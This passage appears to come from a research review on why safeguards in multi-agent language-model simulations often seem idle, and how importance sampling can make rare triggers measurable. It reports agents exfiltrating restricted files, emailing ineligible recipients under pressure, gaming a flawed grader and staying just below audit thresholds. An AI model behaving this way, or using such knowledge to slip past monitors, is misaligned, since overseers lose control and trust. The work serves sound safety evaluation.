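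Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, let ten agents live in a virtual town for 15 days, with more than 120 tools and a town hall where they could pass laws. Four of the five worlds used a single model each, and the fifth used a mixture. The team ran each configuration several times but reports one representative run per world. It chose cheaper models, so more capable ones might behave differently.

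| Simulation | Agents | Length of a run | Runs per condition | Safeguards in regular use | Rarely or never used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | 100, scripted | 500 rounds | 30 | Hidden voting, reputation weighting | Sanctions, dispute limit |
| Ng and Shen | 18, plus up to 16 trolls | 200 rounds | 1 | Mediation, penalties for breach | Complaints, paid punishment |
| Rehm | 5 | Up to 12 rounds | 40 | Catch limits, welfare | Removal of members |
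| Akkil and colleagues | 10 | 15 days | 1 reported | Laws and votes in the Claude world | Votes in the GPT-5-mini world |

Some simulations have many more agents. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) lists two earlier systems with about 1,000 each, but these rely on social norms or instructions in prompts. Akkil and colleagues report that one of them, Project Sid, ran for only four hours. Ruan and Zhang propose combining stakes with automatic freezes and testing them on 50 to 1,000 agents, but Rehm notes that their paper reports no completed evaluation.

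### Which safeguards the agents used

The size of a simulation does not determine whether its safeguards activate. One of Ng and Shen's rule sets has an automatic regulator that checks only the last five rounds. If, for example, an agent cheats in more than 40 per cent of its trades in that period, the regulator first warns it, then fines it and finally suspends it. In the run without formal rules, each agent made about five trades per round, or 25 in five rounds, whereas Johnson's agents averaged six actions in 50 rounds. Trolls that cheat in every trade should meet the regulator's condition soon after they arrive.

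Penalties for breach of contract also activated often. Agents broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due, and for each breach the offender lost six units of utility, twice the value of consuming one traded good. Agents made 57.8 per cent of trades through mediation, in which a neutral party carries out the trade so that neither side can cheat.

Agents were much less willing to use safeguards that cost them something. Filing a complaint cost one unit, plus a fine if the complaint was invalid, and few cheats faced prosecution. Agents could also pay one unit to inflict three units of damage on a cheat, but they tended to leave this to others. More rounds would not necessarily change that, because agents would still have an incentive to let someone else pay.

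Results varied with these little-used safeguards, whereas Johnson's left the results unchanged. Honest agents' total utility was 1,209 without formal rules, 852 with complaints and 685 with paid punishment. The gap appeared in the first 50 rounds, before any trolls arrived. Language-model agents read about a rule in their instructions, so it may affect them even if nobody uses it. Chance could also account for some of the gap, since each version was run only once. The models choose their words partly at random, so even two runs with the same rules would differ. Researchers can therefore rarely rely on identical rows to show that a safeguard was idle, and they need to log each activation.

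In the Emergence World study, agents' use of proposals and votes depended heavily on the model. In the Claude world, agents made 58 proposals and cast 332 votes, 98 per cent of them in favour. In the GPT-5-mini world, some agents made proposals but nobody voted. Agents can remove one another by a 70 per cent vote. ThePrint, citing *The Guardian*, reports that one population drafted an "agent removal act" and used it on an agent that voted for its own deletion.

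Stakes activate readily in simulations that include cheats and frequent audits. *AME* (2026), a paper on paying contributors to generative AI, simulates 100 agents that learn from their rewards over 500 rounds, the same size as Johnson's simulation. Without constraints, the agents' rate of honest behaviour fell to 1.2 per cent, but with stakes and a random audit rate of 10 per cent, it ended at 89.1 per cent. If each agent acts once per round, each run includes about 5,000 audits.

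*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) simulates operators who put up a stake to guarantee that they run AI models correctly. Taking the whole stake for any detected fault caused cheating operators losses of 84 to 87 per cent. It also wiped out the stake of any honest operator that an audit wrongly flagged, a harm that is visible only when the penalty activates.

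### Whether an idle safeguard is superfluous

The agents in Johnson's simulation never triggered a sanction, and removing sanctions did no measurable damage in either scenario. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the protocol doesn't need them under the conditions simulated. Johnson concedes that there is no direct evidence that sanctions are necessary or effective. The case for keeping them rests on Elinor Ostrom's research into how communities manage shared resources, and on the argument that a suspended agent can do less harm.

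Johnson suggests that sanctions might matter when a trusted agent turns malicious. But the adaptive agents already do this, and ten of them per run triggered no sanctions under high adversity. This weakens the case for sanctions somewhat, although the thresholds may also have been too lenient for these agents. Johnson also suggests that the threat of sanctions could deter sophisticated agents, but simulations can't test this with scripted agents that ignore threats.

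The objection assumes that a safeguard would have activated if the agents had needed it. Rehm's fishery shows why that assumption is unsafe. In its harshest version, the fish cannot feed all five agents, so the group must remove someone or draw on savings to avoid starvation. Across all three versions of the fishery, about 465 of 2,171 proposals would have removed someone, but only about 13 of those became law. In the harshest version, one of 40 communities lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. When the agents could reason at greater length, 11 of 40 did, and all 11 had removed members.

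Rehm also gave some communities a treasury stocked in advance. They hardly ever proposed removals, and again 11 in 40 avoided starvation, ten of them with all five members. Removal was therefore rare both in communities that needed it and in communities that had found a better solution. We have to look at what happened to the agents to tell the two apart. The GPT-5-mini world is a more extreme case, since nobody voted on any proposal and all ten agents died.

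Whether an operator should keep sanctions depends on how much harm they prevent when they activate, which Johnson's simulation cannot measure. If sanctions activate in 1 per cent of runs, they are worth keeping if the harm prevented in each of those runs is more than 100 times the cost of maintaining them for one run. Thirty runs would miss a 1 per cent event 74 per cent of the time, so the absence of activations is weak evidence against keeping them.

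A rule that has not yet activated can also seem more harmless than it is. Before each vote in the fishery, the program tries out the proposed law on the current state and shows the agents its effects. If a law removes members only under conditions that do not yet hold, the preview shows nobody leaving. Rehm varied when one such law would remove a member. Agents approved it 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the member who would go at once, and 55 per cent when the removal would come in a later round. A gap remained when agents were shown the full code, even though most of them described the removal in their own words.

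## Safeguards that were switched on and changed little

More agents or more rounds might have activated Johnson's idle sanctions. Other null results would persist at any scale, because either the safeguard activated often and the agents ignored it, or something other than a short run kept it from activating.

### Frequent audits of agents that cannot adapt

Aiersilan and Savitt varied the audit probability in SWARM from zero to 50 per cent, with five seeds per setting. They measured toxicity, which is the average estimated probability that an interaction the agents accepted was not beneficial. Toxicity was 0.2985 without audits and 0.2998 at the highest audit rate. It varied by about 0.01 between seeds, so the audits made no detectable difference.

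Rarity can't explain this, because even a run with only 100 interactions would have had about 50 audits at the highest rate. The results at a 25 per cent audit rate are identical to those of the paper's "strict governance" scenario, so both apparently used the same seven agents, four of which were opportunistic, deceptive or adversarial. Welfare fell from 111.9 to 106.7 as audits became more frequent, which suggests that agents paid fines. But if fines explain the whole decline, they totalled only about five units per run, roughly what two beneficial interactions produce.

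Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that audits may already deter as much as they can at low rates, or that the penalties are too weak. The first explanation is hard to accept because toxicity was just as low without audits. The penalties do look weak, but stronger ones wouldn't have helped, because fines don't affect how much progress an agent makes on a task. That progress is drawn from a distribution with a mean of 0.8 for honest agents and 0.4 for opportunistic ones. The strict scenario also has a tax and a circuit breaker, which may have dealt with the worst agents before the audits could have an effect.

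The same paper tested a charge for harm, which has no trigger and applies to every interaction. Agents paid a share of the expected harm they caused, set at six levels from nothing to the full amount. Toxicity was 0.3150 at every level, with the same standard deviation, while welfare fell in a straight line from 262 to −68. The straight line means that the same interactions took place at every level and only the charge changed, so the safeguard did not change agents' behaviour. If both parties to an interaction pay, the 330-point fall in welfare implies that the charge applied to about 260 interactions per run.

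In a companion study, toxicity was 34 per cent lower when the threshold for accepting an interaction could adapt than when it was fixed, and welfare recovered strongly. This improvement cannot be credited to the price, because agents in both conditions paid it in full. An adaptive filter can reduce toxicity by rejecting more bad interactions, and the learning agents that Aiersilan and Savitt describe improve their work when it is rejected. To isolate the effect of the price, they would have to compare adaptive agents with and without it.

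Replacing scripts with language models does not guarantee that agents adapt. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had groups of four Qwen 2.5 models play ten rounds of a public goods game. Each player receives 20 tokens per round, and every token it contributes returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so contributing helps the group but leaves the contributor with fewer tokens. People typically start by giving about half and then give less. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size, and the models did not defect in the last round even when told it was the last. These are fairly small, older models, and Teo cites a benchmark in which other models did defect at the end. Researchers therefore need to check whether the agents in their own simulation adapt.

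SWARM also includes stakes, but none of the paper's five ablations varies them. According to the package page, stakes are meant to filter out undercapitalised agents, and even a simulation with scripted agents could test whether they do.

### Circuit breakers without a trip count

Unlike a fine, a freeze can restrain even scripted agents. SWARM's breaker freezes an agent when its running toxicity exceeds a threshold or it accumulates too many violations.

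| Toxicity threshold | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 108 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| 0.65 | 0.327 | 147 |
| 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |

The results at 0.65 and 0.80 match to the last reported digit, including the standard deviations. This suggests that the safeguards tripped in the same way at both settings, if they tripped at all. The limit on violations was presumably the same in both and may have frozen the same agents.

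Toxicity alone probably tripped few breakers at the 0.80 threshold. The program converts a quality score v between −1 and 1 into p = 1/(1 + e^(−2v)), so toxicity cannot exceed 0.88, and an agent needs a score below −0.69 to exceed 0.80. An appendix lists the average toxicity of adversarial agents as 0.90, which would trip breakers at both thresholds but is higher than the formula allows. A count of freezes would show how often the breakers tripped.

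The breaker had a clear effect at a threshold of 0.35. Toxicity was 0.027 lower than at 0.65, more than twice the standard deviation between seeds, but welfare was also about a quarter lower. At 0.20 the breaker probably froze honest agents too, because their average toxicity of about 0.26 is above that threshold.

A mismatched baseline undermines the paper's headline result that strict governance cut welfare by 40 per cent without reducing toxicity. The ungoverned baseline has five agents, none adversarial, and different payoffs. If the governed population was worse but produced the same toxicity of 0.300, the safeguards may well have helped. Toxicity rose when Aiersilan and Savitt loosened only the breaker.

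An average over accepted interactions can also hide a breaker that acts too much. In a scenario where four of the eight agents were adversarial, toxicity was 0.308, close to the baseline, even though all interaction had stopped well before the end. The epochs in which nobody could trade had no accepted interactions, so they did not affect the average.

de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, switched a breaker off entirely. Their system, built at the bank Santander, shortlists options for financial tasks such as fraud detection. An AI agent scores the options, and fixed rules outside its control decide which ones a person sees. The breaker halts output after two anomalies within a window of seven. One ablation raised the threshold to 999, which disables it, and another lowered it to one anomaly within a window of two.

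The paper reports the share of runs that ended without output, but not how often the breaker tripped. The published fractions fit 90 runs per setting, with each of 15 tasks run once without an attack and once under each of five attacks.

| Breaker | Runs without output (of 90) | Successful attacks (of 75) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 34 |
| Disabled | 4 | 36 |
| Aggressive | 2 | 36 |

Four runs produced no output with the breaker disabled, so something else must have stopped them. Several parts of the system could have done this, including a gate that blocks options with missing disclosures. The counts don't support de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz's conclusion that the breaker's sensitivity mainly affects how often the system intervenes. More runs stopped without the breaker (four) than with it (one), and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

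The normal breaker probably never tripped, since it needs two anomalies and only one run ended without output. This isn't certain, because some anomalies only produce a warning. The paper acknowledges that most combinations had few runs and that rare events may be under-sampled.

In two further ablations, stricter rules blocked every run. These runs may have met the breaker's condition many times, but they had no output left for it to stop.

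### A control that never fires because another acts first

Masking is easier to see in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026), which reports results for different combinations of controls. The simulated agent works for a fictional Hong Kong asset management firm with 38 staff and emails quarterly updates to clients. Only 14 of the 415 records in the database belong to people who are allowed to receive the updates. A manager then complains up to six times that the agent has reached too few people.

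Three of the controls can change what the agent does. One states the job's purpose in every turn, one limits searches to eligible clients, and one checks each email before it goes out. A fourth only keeps a log. With none of these controls and only a vague job description, the agent emailed ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs, and in the worst run it reached 220 recipients.

| Active controls, besides the log | Runs with overly broad searches | Attempts stopped by the final check | Runs with ineligible recipients |
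|---|---|---|---|
| None (and no log) | 15 of 15 | – | 13 of 15 |
| Purpose, search limit, final check | 0 of 15 | 0 | 0 of 15 |
| Purpose, final check | 11 of 15 | 0 | 0 of 15 |
| Final check | 15 of 15 | 2 to 12 per run | 0 of 15 |

The final check never fired when all the controls were active, so removing only that check would probably have changed nothing. But it stopped every attempt to email an ineligible person when it was the only active control. Running all the controls together for longer wouldn't have revealed that the check worked, as long as the search limit kept ineligible contacts away from the agent.

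These runs do not support Voroshilov's conclusion that each control is sufficient by itself. No setting tested the search limit alone. The stated purpose seems to have been enough in the 15 runs without the search limit, since the final check had nothing to stop. But 15 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18 per cent. In 15 separate runs under the same pressure, where the purpose stated in the configuration was the only active control, the agent emailed ineligible people in 4.

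The final check therefore looks like a useful backup, but an inefficient one to rely on alone. Runs with only the final check took 38 to 51 steps, compared with 19 to 25 for runs with all the controls, because the agent kept making attempts that the check rejected.

### Rules that stop the attempt itself

A safeguard may also have nothing to block because agents no longer try to break the rule. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) separates attempted from completed violations in the first experiments of a research programme called POLIS. A language model has to complete a task using a restricted file. It can use a specialist inside its own organisation or go through an outside organisation, but sending the file out requires approval or authorised removal of sensitive content. The outside route is worth 10 points, and the immediate internal option is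 worth between 2 and 10.

Four models completed 384 episodes under each set of rules. With no stated restriction and no enforcement, they sent the file out improperly in 46 episodes. A detailed written rule reduced both attempts and violations to zero. A guard that checked the file's original permissions also allowed no violations, but it had to block attempts in 51 episodes.

An operator who counted only violations would rate the written rule and the guard as equally effective. If both were active, the guard would probably have nothing to block, so removing it would show no effect. POLIS did not test that combination. Abdullah X calculates that zero attempts in 384 episodes is consistent with a true attempt rate of up to about 1 per cent, so the guard might still be worth keeping.

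The written rule explained what was forbidden but threatened no penalty, so it prevented violations by instruction rather than by deterrence in the strict sense. The agents facing the guard knew that it would check every action, yet they attempted violations about as often as agents with no rule committed them. A blocked attempt set them back very little, because they kept control of the task, and in 44 of the 51 episodes they went on to finish it legitimately. A guard can contain violations without deterring anyone from attempting them if failed attempts have almost no consequences.

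### Penalties that agents read about and penalties they experience

An operator can announce a penalty or leave agents to discover it by being punished. The choice matters most when the penalty is rare. Suppose cheating earns an extra $1 per action but carries a 0.1 per cent chance of losing a $1,500 stake. The expected penalty is $1.50, so cheating loses 50 cents per action on average. An agent that knows these figures and can do the arithmetic has no reason to cheat.

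An agent that learns only from its own results may come to the opposite conclusion. After 500 dishonest actions, the chance that it has been slashed at least once is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39 per cent. The other 61 per cent of agents have each gained $500, and nothing in their experience gives them a reason to stop. In a run of 300 actions, only 26 per cent would be slashed, and it takes about 3,000 actions for that share to reach 95 per cent.

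Adding agents doesn't solve this. A simulation with 1,000 cheating agents would produce hundreds of slashings within 500 actions, more than enough to study how slashing affects an agent's finances. But about 610 agents would not have been slashed, and they could learn from slashing only by seeing what happened to the others.

People show a similar difference. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (Ludvig and Spetch, 2011) summarises earlier experiments in which people gave rare outcomes too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learned about them from experience. According to *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, this underweighting applies to events with a probability below 20 per cent, which is far above a 0.1 per cent chance of slashing. In *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, explaining what caused a punishment led some participants to avoid it,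 but how well this worked depended on the pattern of punishment they had experienced.

Announcing a safeguard to language models seems to work best when the announcement spells out the consequences. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) offered models a choice between truthful and distorted reports under two audit rules, one that rewarded suppressing information and one that rewarded honesty. When models were shown the expected payoff of every option, they almost always chose the option with the highest payoff. When they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often. A simulation whose prompt says only that "some actions are audited" may therefore underestimate how well audits can deter.

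The frequency of a penalty matters even when agents experience it thousands of times. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to produce answers that a flawed automatic grader scored highly. In each audit, a more reliable grader replaced the score, and the model lost points if the flawed grader had overrated the answer by more than a set tolerance. The researchers varied the audit probability and adjusted the fine to keep the product of the two constant. A standard economic model of crime predicts that deterrence will then be the same at every audit probability.

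Judges then compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before this training. They preferred the new answers 66.6 per cent of the time without audits, 67.2 per cent with severe audits of 2 per cent of answers, and 71.4 per cent with mild audits of 20 per cent. Training involved about 307,000 answers, so the 2 per cent rate still triggered roughly 6,000 audits. These audits barely improved the quality of the answers, but they halved the share of the score gain that the reliable grader failed to confirm, from 41 to 20 per cent.

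Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to unstable learning, since a few heavily fined answers can dominate an update to the model. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and agents that learn from their memory or instructions may respond differently. But a human experiment in *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation* found a similar pattern, with participants avoiding mild, frequent punishment more than severe, infrequent punishment.

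Agents that know a trigger may also learn to stay just short of it. When Wang and colleagues audited answers whose scores crossed a fixed threshold, they found 3.7 per cent more answers than expected just below it, although the difference from random audits could be due to chance. POLIS found a related side effect when it revealed a cap of 30 units each to agents sharing computing capacity. When the agents were trying to maximise the group's welfare, requests for exactly 30 rose from 2 to 16 out of 256 among those that needed less. If a breaker trips less often for reasons like these, the drop in activations does not show that harm has fallen.

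### Records that distinguish the causes

Researchers can separate most of these explanations by recording activations and attempted violations, testing each safeguard alone and including agents that can adapt.

| Cause of the null result | Activations | Attempted violations | Most useful extra test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger never met | None, even when tested alone | Too few, or of the wrong kind | Force the trigger to be met |
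| Agents cannot respond | Often many | Same with and without the safeguard | Use agents that can adapt |
| Another safeguard acts first | Few or none | May continue, but another safeguard blocks them | Test the safeguard alone |
| Deterrence | Few or none | Fewer than without the rule | Remove the rule and its announcement |

The activation log should record why the safeguard acted and what it did. SWARM's breaker can be triggered by accumulated violations or by a toxicity threshold, so a freeze caused by violations is not evidence about the threshold. A safeguard can also activate without ultimately preventing a violation. In POLIS, a weaker guard checked the file's current label instead of its original permissions. It blocked attempts in 32 episodes, but the agent later broke the rule in eight of them.

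Attempted violations need to be recorded separately from completed ones. In an early analysis, Voroshilov counted emails as sent even when the final check had refused them, which reversed the result of the ablation. His simulated database also returned the most compliant records first, so even a broad search could not reach ineligible people. He found this fault by looking for ways the test might be protecting the agent, and discarded 45 runs. A log may therefore contain no attempts because the simulation made violations impossible.

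Testing each safeguard on its own adds few settings. With four safeguards, a conventional ablation needs five settings: one with all four on, and four that each turn one off. Adding each safeguard alone and a setting with none brings the total to ten, compared with 16 for every possible combination. Single-safeguard runs reveal backups that stay idle when all the safeguards are on, but some interactions appear only in the six remaining combinations.

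The researcher should first confirm that adaptive agents respond to a penalty that is frequent, severe and clearly explained. If they don't, the researcher can learn little about a rare penalty from their failure to respond to it. Comparing agents that are told the rule with agents that must discover it separates the effect of announcing the rule from the effect of experiencing it.

Some of the missing counts may already be in the logs. SWARM records every interaction, and de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz kept structured logs of all their runs, so both teams could check how often their breakers tripped without running another simulation.

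## Importance sampling, which makes the trigger common and corrects for it

Better records can show that a trigger was never met, but they can't produce more activations. Plain Monte Carlo can, but slowly. Measuring the activation rate with a relative error of 10 per cent requires about 100 activations, which takes about 100/p trials if each trial has probability p of producing one. For the breaker that freezes an agent after five violations in 50 rounds, p is 0.32 per cent, so this takes about 31,000 windows. For a one-in-a-billion event, it takes about 100 billion trials (Owen, 2018, *Monte Carlo*).

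Importance sampling simulates from altered probabilities, called the proposal distribution, that make the event common. The researcher then weights each run to correct for how much more or less often the proposal produces it than the original probabilities would. Bai, Lam and Engelke (2022), in *Rare-Event Simulation Without Variance Reduction*, estimated the chance that ten random numbers from a standard normal distribution average at least 2, which is about one in eight billion. All 1,000 of their plain Monte Carlo estimates, each from a million samples, were zero. Importance sampling with the same number of samples gave estimates that varied by only 0.3 per cent.

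### Why the estimate is unbiased

Let x be a path, meaning a complete record of the random events in one run. The original simulation produces it with probability p(x) and the proposal with probability q(x). The probability of the trigger is the sum of p(x) over all paths that meet it, and multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

*P(trigger) = Σ p(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)]*

The right-hand side is the average, under the proposal, of a quantity that equals the likelihood ratio p(x)/q(x) for paths that meet the trigger and zero for all others. To estimate it, the researcher simulates N paths from the proposal, adds up the likelihood ratios of those that meet the trigger, and divides by N.

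The average of this estimate over many repetitions is exactly P(trigger) if the proposal can produce every path by which the original system could meet the trigger. If q(x) is zero for some of those paths, the sum omits them and the average is too low by their total probability.

Any proposal that satisfies this condition gives an unbiased estimate, but the variance can differ enormously between proposals. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) therefore describes the choice of proposal as the key design problem. Beck and Zuev show that the ideal proposal is the original distribution restricted to runs in which the trigger occurs. Every weight then equals P(trigger), so a single run gives the exact answer. However, constructing this proposal requires already knowing P(trigger).

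### Five violations in 50 rounds

To apply the method to the circuit breaker, raise the violation rate from 2 to 10 per cent. A particular sequence of 50 rounds with k violations has probability 0.02^k × 0.98^(50−k) in the original simulation and 0.10^k × 0.90^(50−k) under the proposal. Its weight is therefore:

*w(k) = (0.2)^k × (0.98/0.90)^(50−k)*

The weight for five violations is 0.00032 × 46.2, or about 0.0148, and for six it is 0.0027. The breaker now trips in 57 per cent of windows, so 300 windows produce about 171 freezes. About 55 of these follow exactly five violations and 46 follow six. The weights of all 171 add up to about 0.96, and dividing by 300 gives 0.32 per cent, the correct answer.

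The number of windows needed depends on how much the weights vary. If we count windows without a freeze as zero, the average squared weight is 4.03 times the square of the true probability. The relative variance of one window is therefore 3.03, and dividing by 0.1² gives about 300 windows for a 10 per cent error. Plain Monte Carlo has a relative variance of about 310, so it needs 31,000 windows.

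The binomial formula gives the same 0.32 per cent without any simulation, but only because these agents act independently at a fixed rate. Importance sampling can also handle agents that trade, imitate and punish one another, because the weight depends only on the probabilities the researcher changed.

The researcher can also use the same 300 windows to estimate what a freeze does, by taking a weighted average of the outcomes after each freeze. The weights are needed because freezes after ten violations are much rarer in the original system than freezes after five. Windows with exactly five violations carry 85 per cent of the weight, although they make up a third of the freezes. Owen describes a standard measure of effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. By this measure, the 171 freezes are equivalent to about 74 equally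 weighted ones, whereas plain Monte Carlo would produce one freeze in 300 windows.

The violation rate should return to 2 per cent as soon as the breaker trips. Otherwise the researcher observes how a freeze affects agents that misbehave five times as often as normal, and has to correct for that as well. Restoring the rate then also makes the weights more even, which reduces the number of windows needed from 300 to about 160.

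### Choosing the altered probabilities

It may seem that a higher violation rate is always better because it produces more freezes, but the example shows otherwise.

| Violation rate in the simulation | Windows with a freeze | Windows needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (original) | 0.32% | 31,000 |
| 5% | 10% | 1,100 |
| 10% | 57% | 300 |
| 20% | 98% | 2,400 |
| 30% | 99.98% | 132,000 |

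At a violation rate of 30 per cent, nearly every window has a freeze, but the method needs four times as many windows as plain Monte Carlo. A typical window contains 15 violations, but freezes in the original system nearly always follow five or six. Only one window in 1,800 has exactly five, and its weight is about 5. Half the samples of 300 windows contain no window with five or six violations, and those samples give estimates less than a tenth of the true value.

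Dean and Dupuis (2007), in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation*, warn that choosing a proposal by standard rules of thumb can give much worse results than plain Monte Carlo. The errors come from paths that the proposal rarely produces but that have very large weights. These weights are likelihood ratios, which have no upper limit, and the instability may not appear until the researcher has generated a very large number of samples.

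A common way to choose the proposal is exponential tilting, which multiplies the probability of each outcome by e^(θk), where k is the number of violations, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If violations are independent, this only changes the violation rate. A natural choice of θ makes the average number of violations equal the threshold, which here is five in 50 rounds, or 10 per cent. *On Monte Carlo Estimation of Large Deviations Probabilities* (Sadowsky, 1996) extends earlier proofs that tilting is close to optimal for certain very rare events.

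When the threshold is harder to translate into a rate, the cross-entropy method can find a rate through trial runs. It simulates at the current rate, selects the runs in which the event occurred, and sets the next rate from their weighted average behaviour. If the event never occurred, the method temporarily lowers the threshold. In the breaker example, it might begin with windows that have at least three violations, which make up 8 per cent of windows at the original rate. These average 3.3 violations, so the next rate is 6.5 per cent. At that rate, 23 per cent of windows reach five violations, and their weighted average of 5.17 violations gives a rate of 10.3 per cent.

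Simulations of populations with more complicated interactions have more settings to alter. Clémençon, Cousien and colleagues (2013), in *On Computer-Intensive Simulation and Estimation Methods for Rare Event Analysis*, describe how to make large epidemics common in a simulation by raising the infection rate and slowing recovery. The weight that corrects for these changes depends on every infection and recovery, and on how many people were infectious in between. They call these methods "intrusive" because the researcher must be able to run modified versions of the simulator. They also find that good modifications are hard to identify for most epidemic models, which lack the necessary theory.

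A proposal doesn't have to be perfect. *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) builds proposals from approximations and notes that extra samples can compensate if the approximation is not too far off. A proposal can also change during a run, as in the schemes in *Subsolutions of an Isaacs equation and efficient schemes for importance sampling* (Dupuis and Wang, 2005). In the breaker example, the simulation could raise the violation rate only while the agent can still reach five violations before the window ends.

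### Weights that degenerate

The weight of a path is the product of one factor for each altered event, so altering many events can make the weight extremely variable. Owen gives an example with only ten altered events, the random lengths of the tasks in a software project. The project takes 18 days on average, and the aim is to estimate how often it takes more than 70. When Owen made every task four times as long on average, one of the 10,000 runs had 43 per cent of the total weight, and the whole sample was equivalent to about five equally weighted runs.

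Owen solved the problem by lengthening only the four tasks on the critical path, where a delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 runs, he estimated the probability at 3.2 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 1 per cent of that figure. The variance was about 1,200 times lower than under plain Monte Carlo.

Long simulations offer many more ways to make this mistake. Suppose a researcher raises an agent's violation rate for all 500 rounds of a run but wants to know only whether the breaker trips in the last 50. Each altered round multiplies the average squared weight by 1.071, so the first 450 rounds multiply it by about 27 trillion. This raises the number of runs needed from 300 to about 10^16, even though those rounds don't affect the freeze.

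Researchers who evaluate one decision rule using records of another call this the curse of horizon. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the error can double with every additional step. Dividing by the sum of the weights, a common way to stabilise such estimates, does not remove the problem.

One remedy is to leave irrelevant rounds unaltered. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) proposes another, which is to drop negligible states from the weight. Dropping them is safe only if they don't affect the trigger. If a fine in round 100 makes an agent more careful in round 480, round 100 has to stay in the calculation.

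*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) avoids the long product of probability ratios by reweighting single steps according to how often each situation occurs. This suits long-run averages such as violations per round. A breaker that counts violations over 50 rounds depends on many steps together, so the description of each step would have to include the agent's recent record.

Adding agents can have the same effect as adding rounds. *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2018) shows that the sample needed to estimate a general average grows as the exponential of the divergence between the original distribution and the proposal. Raising the violation rate from 2 to 10 per cent adds 0.051 to the divergence for each agent in each round. Altering one agent for a window of 50 rounds therefore requires a sample on the order of e^2.6, or 13. Altering ten agents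 for 500 rounds requires one on the order of e^256, or about 10^111.

To learn how a market responds to one freeze, it is therefore better to alter only one agent in one window. But altering many agents can work well for the breaker that stops all trading when violations reach 4 per cent of agent-rounds. With ten agents, raising everyone's violation rate to 4 per cent for one window alters 500 agent-rounds, yet about 330 windows are enough for a 10 per cent error. This is because the weight, like the trigger, depends only on the total number of violations, so all windows near the threshold have similar weights.

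That result holds only if the agents are independent. *Importance Sampling for Portfolio Credit Risk* (Glasserman and Li, 2003) studies the corresponding problem of many borrowers defaulting at once, and finds that dependence between borrowers complicates the choice of proposal. If a shared software update can make all agents misbehave together, the proposal should make both faulty updates and individual violations more common.

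### Routes that the proposal misses

A faulty update can also make an estimate wrong while it still looks precise. Suppose that in three windows out of 1,000, a faulty update makes an agent break the rule in every round, and that the true probability of a freeze is 0.62 per cent. A researcher who doesn't know about the update raises only the ordinary violation rate, to 10 per cent. With 300 windows, there is a 41 per cent chance that no faulty update occurs. The estimate is then about 0.32 per cent, with an apparent relative error of 10 per cent, and the researcher cannot tell from the results that half of the risk is missing. The method is still unbiased, because other samples contain one or more faulty updates and give estimates that are too high.

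Beck and Zuev demonstrate the problem with a physical system that random forces can push past a limit in either of two directions. A proposal that covered both directions gave the correct probability of 0.34 per cent, and its estimates varied by 8.3 per cent between repetitions. A proposal that covered only one direction gave 0.18 per cent, but its estimates varied by only 5.5 per cent, which made the wrong answer look more reliable.

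Automatic searches for a proposal can fail in the same way. In one of Owen's examples, an event can occur if either of two random quantities is large. The cross-entropy method produced a proposal that favored one of them and underestimated the probability by about half. Glasserman and Wang (1997) show in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* that tilting can even produce infinite variance when an event can happen in more than one way. They solve this by giving explicit weight to the less likely ways.

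For the breaker, that means a mixture in which, for example, half of the windows have a faulty update and the other half have a violation rate of 10 per cent. About 160 windows are then enough to estimate the full 0.62 per cent with a 10 per cent error. A share of the runs can also come from the original simulation, and if that share is one tenth, no weight can exceed 10. This limits the damage from a poor proposal but does little to find a route that nobody has thought of.

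In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) aim for a guaranteed upper bound on the failure probability instead of an exact estimate. Their method, Deep-PrAE, first runs a sample of cases and records which ones fail. It assumes that making a failing case more extreme never makes it safe, so any case milder than an observed safe one must also be safe. The method counts every other case as a possible failure.

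A neural network fits a smooth boundary around this enlarged failure region. The program then searches for the points where the system is most likely to enter the region and includes all of them in the proposal distribution. Because the region contains every true failure, its probability is an upper bound on the failure rate, apart from sampling error.

In a test where the true probability was known, estimates from a simple cross-entropy proposal were about 50 per cent too low, although their estimated relative error was typically below 5 per cent. Deep-PrAE's bounds contained the true value, but they are conservative. In another test, the upper bounds were up to 2.5 times the true probability.

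The guarantee also depends on the assumption about extreme cases. A breaker that counts scripted agents' violations satisfies this assumption, since an extra violation never prevents a freeze. But if an early violation can lead to a fine that makes the agent behave better, a run with more early violations may be safer, and the bound could be too low.

### Agents that react to the altered probabilities

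Unlike loan portfolios and software projects, agents may change their behaviour when a researcher alters the odds. The probability of a path contains factors for external events, such as the audit lottery, and factors for the agents' choices. If the researcher alters only the lottery, the factors for the agents' choices cancel out of the ratio p(x)/q(x), provided that the same history leads to the same choices with the same probabilities as it would under the original odds.

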